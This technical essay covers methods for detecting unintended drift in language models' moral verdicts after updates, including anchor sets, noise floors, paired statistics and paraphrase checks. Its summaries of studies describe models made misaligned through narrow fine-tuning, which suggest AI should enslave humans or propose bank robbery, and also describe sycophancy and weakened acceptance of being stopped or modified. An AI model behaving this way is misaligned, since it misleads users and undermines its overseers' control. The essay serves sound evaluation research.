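# Testing a model's moral judgments for drift where no settled verdicts exist

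## What a set of settled moral cases leaves unchecked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether a white lie to a dying relative is acceptable, or whether it matters how a farm keeps its hens. The model computes its answers from billions of numerical parameters. Developers can't look up its view on lying or on how hens are kept in the code, so they have to ask it to find out.

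Training sets a model's parameters in stages. The model first learns from a very large body of text, and developers then post-train it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the post-training sequence for its own models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or earlier models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

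A model's opinions can change during training without anyone intending it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 value-laden questions to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during post-training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change happened early in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. When the same model was instead fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions that nobody assembled to teach a view on immigration, that probability rose by only 0.01 and the model moved 0.15 towards supporting immigration.

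Updating a finished model usually involves more post-training, which changes its parameters. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a change in parameters can change behaviour anywhere, not just on the task that motivated the update. Value drift here means an unintended change in a model's moral judgments after an update, whether or not the change is for the worse.

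### The anchor set and its blind spot

One defence against drift is to keep an anchor set, a fixed list of moral cases with settled verdicts that an updated model must still get right. A verdict is the model's answer to a case, reduced to a category such as "permissible" or "wrong". A typical anchor case might describe a nurse who falsifies a patient's record to hide a mistake, with the settled verdict that this is wrong. The developer puts every case to the new version and counts the verdicts that have changed. Software engineers rerun old tests on new code for the same reasons, because the check takes little effort, is repeatable and doesn't reopen the argument about the right answer. Most published work on the morality of models uses a similar method. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' morality and found that 66 used fixed cases and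 52 compared the model's judgments with some reference answer.

Suppose now that a developer updates version A of a model to version B. The anchor set has 400 cases, about lying, theft, promises, medical consent and violence between people, and B gives the settled verdict on all 400, just as A did. No anchor case concerns animals. B, as it happens, has stopped giving weight to animal suffering. When a user asks whether it is acceptable to move hens into smaller cages to take two cents off the price of a box of eggs, A counts the hens' distress and answers "wrong", while B considers the farmer and the shopper and answers "permissible". (The example is invented, and it will serve throughout.)

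The perfect score shows that the update did no damage on those 400 cases as worded, which rules out a general collapse in the model's moral judgment. It is also fair evidence about cases very similar to the anchor cases. For example, a model that still rates the nurse's conduct as wrong probably gives the same rating to a pharmacist who does the same thing.

How much further the inference extends depends on how the developer picked the 400 cases. If they were a random draw from all the moral questions that users ask, zero changes would put the overall rate of changed verdicts below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing none. A change confined to one topic could still go undetected. If one moral question in 200 concerned animal suffering and B reversed its verdict on every one of them, a random draw of 400 would still include no such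 questions about 13% of the time.

Real anchor sets, however, are made up of cases chosen because people agree about them, rather than drawn at random. This selection works against topics on which people disagree, including the treatment of animals. In the example, the chance of missing the change was therefore 100%, not the 13% that a random draw would give.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) comes close to showing, in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that concern for animals can come and go while scores on other tests stay flat. The researchers trained the model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and it then scored 77% on ANIMA, their 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare. A sister model trained on pro-animal questions and answers scored 40%. The documents produced no significant change on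 standard tests of power-seeking, acceptance of correction, or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so those tests alone would not have revealed their effect. After further training on 2,500 samples of ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals, the model's ANIMA score fell to 48%, and after 5,000 samples it no longer led the sister model.

The concern for animals that eroded in the study was newly instilled, and a longer-standing disposition might hold up better. The scores also came from an AI judge, and nobody had yet checked whether it agreed with human raters. Still, both parts of the example appear in the study. The usual tests did not register a large change in how a model treats animals, and training on something else caused the model to lose that concern.

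### How training on one matter changes others

The best-known evidence that narrow training has wide effects is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. According to the publisher's figures, reported in Mew's *EXPERT REACTION*, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The insecure code alone does not seem to explain this, because it had little effect when the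 researchers presented it as serving an educational purpose.

Ordinary safety tests can miss a model in this state. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* that such a model may keep refusing openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones.

Training on bad data outside of code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, measured on 44 test prompts, while fine-tuning on correct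 answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank. Rewarding inaccurate answers in reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment.

Researchers still disagree about how robust these results are. Kaplan reports that when Craig Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine open models in 2025, they gave misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which the effect appeared but depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to correct the misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers then noticed that much of the improvement came from differences in response length. That result is also a reason for some caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that 200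 benign samples fully reversed the misalignment in one of their models.

For anyone who relies on a fixed list of questions, the most useful follow-up is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the effect. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the field of the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

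shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen's unusual architecture.

They also asked every fine-tuned model the eight questions that most earlier studies had relied on. Models fine-tuned on two of the thirteen datasets, one of insecure code and one of bad mathematics, scored an average of 0.00 on those questions. On the larger test, the insecure code had shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the bad mathematics had shifted deception by 0.31. (Deception started at a rate of 0.50, so a shift of 0.31 means a new rate of about 0.66.) Scores on the eight questions track the overall size of the change quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but they don't show which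 behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Kaplan found the same problem in a preliminary run over seven dimensions of behaviour, where two dimensions moved clearly but the overall score did not.

These experiments don't look much like a routine update. The researchers used deliberately bad data, and a model that recommends bank robbery would probably fail a few anchor cases as well. B's fault is less obvious. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment closer to B's case in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three models on ordinary survey opinions, mixing in varying proportions the majority answers of two groups that differed in party, education or religion. On questions held back from training, the models' answers still moved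 towards whichever group the training favoured, though by less than on the questions it had covered.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standing evaluations, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI concluded that its tests had not been broad or deep enough.

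### Why the list cannot simply grow

The obvious remedy is to add the missing cases, as OpenAI did when it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. For animals, tests already exist. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) provides 1,003 statements expressing prejudice against animals for a model to label morally wrong or morally acceptable. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier animal tests examine what a model writes and do not show whether it acts accordingly when it can use tools. Still, a developer who had thought of animals could have started with these tests.

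*Speciesism in AI* gives a model 100% if it condemns every statement, and more than half of the statements concern animals that people eat. Many thoughtful people would not condemn them all, so a developer who adopts that answer key or its opposite takes a side. Testing only cases on which everyone agrees does not help much. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to set fire to a neighbour's cat, but B can reach the same verdict by reasoning that the cat belongs to the neighbour. The cases that would expose B are the ones in which animal suffering has to outweigh some human benefit, and people disagree about those.

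Software testers call a version of this difficulty the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. Many systems have no such procedure. Often a right answer exists, but checking millions of outputs by hand would take too long. Terragni (2026) observes in *From Untestable to Testable* that with language models, human labelers may not even agree on what a correct output looks like. For moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues give the philosophical reason, which is that where reasonable people can reasonably disagree, there is often no single correct answer to compare with. Hiring more labelers would then measure the disagreement more precisely, but it would not supply a correct answer.

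A tester can check some things about a model's moral judgments without a settled verdict. Terragni gives a toy example from arithmetic, in which someone who doesn't know the square of a number can still insist that the number and its negative have the same square. Consistency checking applies this idea to morals by giving one model related cases and checking whether its verdicts fit together, for instance whether a verdict stays the same when only the wording of the case changes. B might well pass, since a model that consistently ignores animals need not contradict itself. A tester can also generate and search for new cases by having a program or another language model write situations that are on nobody's list, then asking the model being tested to judge them. This could produce a case about a caged hen even if no tester had thought of hens.

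Finally, testers can compare versions by giving A and B the same cases and checking whether their answers differ. The old version's answers then serve as the missing answer key. Testers of ordinary software do this routinely, on what Barr and colleagues call the implicit assumption that the previous version can serve as an oracle. That assumption is shaky for moral verdicts, because A may have been wrong. If A and B disagree about the hens more often than A's own answers differ when it is asked twice, the update has changed something, but somebody still has to decide which version's verdict is better.

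## Measuring a model's ordinary variation

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software normally picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities the model computes. Suppose version A has a 70% chance of answering "wrong" to the hen case. If a tester asks it twice, the two answers will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the model hasn't been updated. A tester who asks A and B once each and gets different verdicts therefore has very little evidence of drift.

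Switching off the random choice reduces a model's ordinary variation but does not eliminate it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran one unmodified model on two machines with the random choice switched off. The outputs still diverged after a few hundred tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) because the machines added rounded numbers in a different order.

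Before looking for drift, a tester has to measure the noise floor, which is the rate at which an unchanged model flips, or changes its verdict, when asked exactly the same question again. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated thousands of moral questions word for word after gaps of days or weeks. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. If two versions of a model disagreed on 5% of cases, that would be well above the noise floor for Sonnet 4.5 (1.2%) but well below it for Luna (14.4%).

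The floor also depends on the cases. A model that answers "wrong" 99% of the time flips on about 2% of repeats, while one that is evenly divided flips on half of them. A floor measured on the anchor set would therefore probably be much too low for contested cases, so the tester has to measure it on the same cases as the comparison.

### Fixing the elicitation format

The elicitation format is how the tester puts the question and collects the answer. It includes the labels, the order of the options, where the instructions appear, and whether the model reasons before it answers. The format has to stay the same throughout, or the tester ends up measuring the effect of changing it.

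Huang's study shows how much of a yes-or-no moral verdict can come from the format. It covers 20 dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others, and ten models in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million trials in all. In each dilemma one course of action breaks a moral rule or does harm for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. A model that says yes when someone asks whether it approves of the first course should say no when someone asks, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the first course when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the share when "no" stands for it. Then

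stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that says "no" to everything has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. Such a model may favor the word "no" or whichever option comes last. Huang separated these two effects by also listing "no" before "yes". Half the sum of the biases under the two orders is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of the position. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position, so its answer to a single yes-or-no question reveals little about its morals.

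Luna, by contrast, had a bias of only −0.08, but showed a pull of +0.42 towards whichever answer was the affirmative one when Huang replaced yes and no with the neutral labels A and B. Even the size of a bias depends on how one measures it, since this pull fell to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, when Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose".

Keeping one format for both versions cancels a constant bias but not a change in the bias, so an update that merely weakened a model's tendency to answer "no" could look like a change in its moral views. To address this, Huang let the model state its decision in its own words and had a second model record which course it had chosen. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% committed to a course, and two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. The recorded stances also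 correlated well with those from numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). This method is probably the better default for a drift test, although the tester then has to measure the recording model's errors.

Parts of the format are easy to overlook. Huang intercepted the messages that command-line programs send to models and found that Anthropic's program, by default, wraps the question in 17,766 characters of instructions about software engineering. Reasoning settings also may not show how much a model reasons. At the "low" setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and with a budget of 8,000 tokens it typically used seven. A tester should log what the model received and how much it reasoned, as well as the settings.

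### The null test and the judge's share of the noise

A null test compares two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise or a fault in the test. In the study of cheaper ways to run models, Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice on 220 prompts and had another model rate every reply from 1 to 7. The two samples differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. A second null condition used a faster text-generation method that, in theory, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It exposed two programming defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

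Kaplan then adapted the method to drift, using a classifier model to sort each reply into a category, and ran the null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On questions about self-interest, two samples of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Some of this noise comes from the judge, which a tester can isolate by scoring the same stored replies twice. When Kaplan did this with 600 replies, the classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The classifier accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons of self-interest, while the tested models' randomness accounted for 73 to 96%. In the earlier study, the judge accounted for 8%. Money for a more precise test is therefore usually better spent on more questions than on a better judge.

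A judge's steady bias does little harm because it applies to both versions and mostly cancels. But if the judge changes between the two scorings, that change looks exactly like drift in the tested model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items. The items can't change, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. Storing every reply and having one judge score both versions' replies together is also sensible.

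### A worked example

Suppose the tester has 1,000 new moral cases, none with a settled verdict. A disagrees with itself on 60 of them, which puts its noise floor at 6%. A's first set of answers disagrees with B's on 90, or 9%. If the two rates were independent, the gap of 3 points would have a standard error of

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 1000) ≈ 0.0118

The gap is then 0.03 / 0.0118, or about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1% of the time.

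But the rates are not independent. They come from the same 1,000 cases, and A's first answers go into both. Cases on which A wavers will often appear in both counts, and those cancel when one count is subtracted from the other. Say 40 cases appear in both. That leaves 20 only in the first count and 50 only in the second, and the standard error becomes

√((0.020 + 0.050 − 0.03²) / 1000) ≈ 0.0083

The same gap is now 3.6 standard errors. With an overlap of 5 cases, roughly the number expected under independence, the gap is 2.6 standard errors again. The tester can't work out the overlap from the totals of 60 and 90, and so needs the record for each case.

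A paired bootstrap handles this without a formula. A program draws 1,000 cases at random from the 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps A's two answers and B's answer to each case together and recalculates the gap. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the interval. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find the difference significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

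Wang splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the model's varying answers to a fixed question and one from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first part. If the tester cares only about these 1,000 cases, only the first part matters. To draw a conclusion about moral cases in general, the tester has to count both parts, and repeating the questions can't make up for having too few cases.

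Rewordings don't count as extra cases either. If a model changes its view of the hens, it will probably change its answer to all six paraphrases of the question, and counting them as six separate findings will overstate the evidence. Kaplan therefore resampled whole questions with their paraphrases. The correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of some comparisons by as much as 3. If the 1,000 cases in the example were 200 situations in five wordings each, and this doubled the variance, the 2.6 standard errors would shrink to 1.8 and the finding would no longer be significant. Similarly, the eight-question test from the early work on emergent misalignment supplies only eight independent units, however many replies a researcher collects.

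B needs its own null test. If A answers "wrong" to a case with probability p and B does so with probability q, they will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two models' disagreement with themselves, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the models are equally likely to answer "wrong". Subtracting only A's disagreement with itself can hide a change. If A answered "wrong" half the time in the hens case and B always answered "permissible", they would disagree half the time, which is as often as A disagrees with itself.

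If B also disagrees with itself on 60 cases, the excess of 30 in 1,000 is the average of (p − q)². That could mean 30 complete reversals, or 120 cases on which the chance of answering "wrong" moved by 50 percentage points. Asking each version many more times about the cases that flipped would help distinguish these possibilities, provided the tester counts only the new answers. The original answers would exaggerate the change, because the cases were chosen for having flipped in them.

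### How large a change could have gone unseen

A test that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one. One way to report its power is to give the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). In the example, it is 3.3 points with the unpaired standard error and 2.3 with the paired one. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

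Kaplan defines the equivalence bound for a particular result as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval of the measured change. One comparison gave a drift of −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so its bound is 2.9 points, which would satisfy a tester who could tolerate a drift of 5 points. Another gave −4.7 points with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Neither change was significant, but the second result is consistent with a drift of 9 points, so it would be wrong to report it as "no drift".

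Researchers should set the tolerance before collecting data. In the earlier study, Kaplan fixed it in advance at 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. In the drift study, the 5-point tolerance was a planning figure, and Kaplan calculated the bounds only after the experiments. Calculating them afterward is fine for describing precision but would be weak grounds for approving a release.

### The drift that reasoning hid

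To test whether the instrument detects real drift, Kaplan deliberately introduced drift into two models. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and the second was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Each comparison used the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers as the reference, so that it would exclude the effect of fine-tuning itself.

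Kaplan used three sets of questions. The first had 30 questions, each in six wordings, and tested self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need. The second had another 30, also in six wordings, and tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. The third had 35 plainly harmful requests, each in a single wording. Kaplan chose questions whose right answers no reasonable reviewer would dispute, so these are not contested moral cases. The same measurement works for contested cases because drift here is the difference between two rates, and a tester could also count how often each version of the model answers "permissible".

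The changes in self-interest, in percentage points relative to the reference, were as follows. Negative numbers mean that the model declined less often.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

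With reasoning on, Qwen looked unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful, even though the test could detect drift as small as about 3 points in that setting. With reasoning off, the same parameters produced a large change. Direct readings of the model's internal activity also showed a change: at 75% harmful data, the reading for power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. The model trained on 75% harmful data gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and on 42% with it off.

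A little reasoning removed most of the drift. In a separate run at 75%, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of it, though the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. Even replacing the reasoning with a string of dots seemed to reduce the drift, from 23 points to 15, but that result is less certain. Kaplan found that the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then gave a good one in under 2% of replies. One possible explanation for the effect is that the fine-tuning data contained no reasoning, so it mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores the influence of the original safety training. Part of the effect is a ceiling, since reasoning brings every version close to a perfect score, but that can't account for 30 points.

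Calling the 75% model's drift "hidden" is a slight overstatement. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and those long deliberations seem to have shown more of the drift. When the software cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points was detectable. Most doses also had only one training run, and nobody has yet shown that reasoning hides drift over such a wide range in larger models.

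The effect of reasoning on moral verdicts is less clear. Huang found that reasoning shrank Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias by 0.70, yet Claude Opus 5's stances moved by only 0.06 on average, on a scale from −1 to +1, between no reasoning and the maximum. Neither model had gone through a harmful update, so this doesn't contradict Kaplan. A tester who checks version B only with reasoning on could still miss a change that appears when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. It is worth running the whole comparison in both settings, though this costs perhaps twice as much.

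### Drift under an unchanged name

A null test that takes ten minutes measures only the variation within those ten minutes, but the service behind a model's name can change over weeks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the parameters behind a model identifier stay fixed, but the software that routes requests and screens them for safety can change. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same identifier, on 768 matched trials. With reasoning off, one measure of the effect of option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while a measure of the yes-no bias stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care. The halving, which an overall score could easily have missed, rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons pointed the same way.

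*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tracked such variation day by day. For 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because Vasilyev reshuffled the list each day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for the Mistral chatbot. Scores from different chatbots on the same day mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so waiting a month usually changed a judgment less than switching chatbots did.

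The exceptions matter more for drift testing. Vasilyev identified three changes in the services that users could hardly have noticed:

- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system in mid-month, with little visible sign beyond some renamed or missing options. Its scores became milder and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale.
- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff on six days, and on those days it rated proposed reforms as less contested.
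- Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. At its highest effort setting it gave a score of zero to 14% of the actions, against 2.5% or less on other days. Nothing in its comments' length or its reported cutoff gave this away, and its cause is unknown.

An apparent change of this kind may come from the service used to reach the model rather than from the model itself. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as a judge under the same dated name in May and June 2026 and got opposite results, which Liu attributes to an unannounced update. But both batches went through a reseller, and a late June run through a different service showed the May pattern again, so the reseller may have caused the difference.

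Kaplan found that the same unmodified model could differ by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. It is therefore best to put the questions to A and B in mixed order, on the same servers and over the same days, and to spread each version's null test over the whole period. If A is no longer available, the tester has only its stored answers, and a difference from B's could come from the update or from anything else that changed in the meantime.

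## Paraphrase and framing checks

A model that judges it wrong to move hens into smaller cages should still judge it wrong when the question mentions a "carton" of eggs instead of a "box". A tester can require this without knowing whether moving the hens is wrong. This kind of rule is called a consistency relation, and it specifies how the verdicts on related cases must relate, whatever the right verdicts are. Software testers call it a metamorphic relation, and Terragni traces the idea to a 1998 technical report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu.

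Formally, a consistency relation is an implication, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write as

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

where x₁ to xₙ are cases and f(x) is the model's verdict on case x. If the input relation Rᵢ holds between the cases, the output relation Rₒ must hold between the verdicts. The simplest example is invariance under rewording, where Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". If the two verdicts differ by more than chance, the tester knows that the wording affected the model, but not which verdict is better. Because a model's answers vary from one asking to the next, the relation should strictly hold between probabilities: the model should be as likely to answer "wrong" to one wording as to the other.

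### From a source case to a flip rate

The tester first chooses source cases. These need no verdicts, so they can come from the contested topics that an anchor set leaves out. Famous thought experiments are a poor choice. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, points out that models have almost certainly read about the runaway trolley in training and may be repeating the textbook answer, which could stay the same however the case is reworded. This is less likely with recent dilemmas from real people.

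A language model then usually writes the variants. It should not be one of the models under test, since a model may respond differently to text in its own style. For that reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the cases for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) and kept it out of the comparison. Cho and colleagues also tested the model that wrote their variants, and they acknowledge that this may have biased their results.

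Next, someone has to verify that the moral content is unchanged, which is easy to get wrong. A rewriting model might turn "move hens into smaller cages" into "increase stocking density". An egg producer would call that a paraphrase, but the new wording no longer brings a cramped bird to mind. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows how strict the instructions can be. In one scenario, rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolor and on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat, and the model must choose which to attend to first. The rewriter had to keep the subject, the object, the setting, every number and the order of the options, and could not add hazards or moral rules. Each check then returned four separate judgments on whether the meaning was the same, the task's constraints survived, the English was natural, and the wording had really changed. The last judgment matters because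 a variant nearly identical to the original will pass any invariance test.

Human checks have limits too. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's variants. They agreed that all 100 kept the core conflict, and both passed 94 overall. But one reviewer reported unintended changes in 19 variants and the other in 8, and the published agreement rate implies that only one variant was flagged by both. A single reader or model will probably miss some changes that another would notice.

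The tester then collects verdicts on all the wordings in one elicitation format and subtracts the noise floor. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, do this with a formula. They put each of five wordings to a model 100 times and record the share of runs in which it took a given action. If s² is the variance of the five shares, p̄ is their mean and n is the number of askings per wording, then

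variance due to wording = s² − p̄(1 − p̄)/n

with negative results set to zero. Suppose version A answers "wrong" to five wordings of the hen question 90%, 85%, 70%, 60% and 45% of the time. The mean is 70% and s² is 0.0338. Random sampling alone would produce a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.0021. That leaves 0.0317, a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, which comes from the wording. If the shares had been 74%, 72%, 70%, 68% and 66%, s² would be 0.0010, less than chance would produce, and the tester would have no evidence that wording mattered.

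Early work on moral consistency scored free-text answers instead of verdicts. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) took 10,000 moral questions, had a model write five paraphrases of each, and kept those that an automatic score rated as close in meaning but different in wording. Eleven models answered the paraphrases. *SaGE* then generated the "rule of thumb" each answer seemed to follow and measured how similar the rules were across paraphrases. On a scale where higher scores mean more consistency, the best model scored 0.681. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4, and consistency did not track accuracy on other benchmarks. Those models are long out of date, and the score doesn't translate into a flip rate. More recently, *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) converted free-text answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions between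 them.

### Retelling 2,939 everyday dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study is the most useful for comparing different kinds of rewording. They collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. Each model judged every original post three times, and its majority verdict served as the reference. The models then judged eleven variants of each post, giving 129,156 judgments in total. Any verdict that differed from the reference counted as a flip.

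Three variants made surface edits that removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added a trivial detail, such as a remark about the weather. Two retold the post from a different point of view, either as a first-person dilemma without the forum's slang or as a neutral story about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive cue, such as the narrator admitting guilt or reporting that friends approved.

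In a separate experiment, the researchers left the text alone and changed the prompt's layout. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (a field for standing instructions that comes before the user's message), or removed the instructions and let another model classify the free-form reply. The flip rates were as follows.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
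|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little beyond ordinary variation, because the models also gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of the unaltered posts. But that figure overstates the noise, because it counts a post if any of three identical runs differs from the others. If a model chooses between two verdicts and gives the less common one with probability ε, three runs will disagree with probability 3ε(1 − ε), but two runs will disagree with probability only 2ε(1 − ε). The flip rate between two runs is therefore about two-thirds of 8.3%, or 5.5%. A majority of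 three is also a steadier reference than a single run, so noise alone should produce a flip rate between 2.8% and 5.5%. Surface edits probably raised the flip rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which flipped on 7.3% of the edited posts but gave inconsistent verdicts on only 3.9% of the originals, even counting any disagreement among the three runs.

Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far above the noise floor however that floor is calculated. Third-person retelling flipped 27.3% and first-person retelling 21.3%. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

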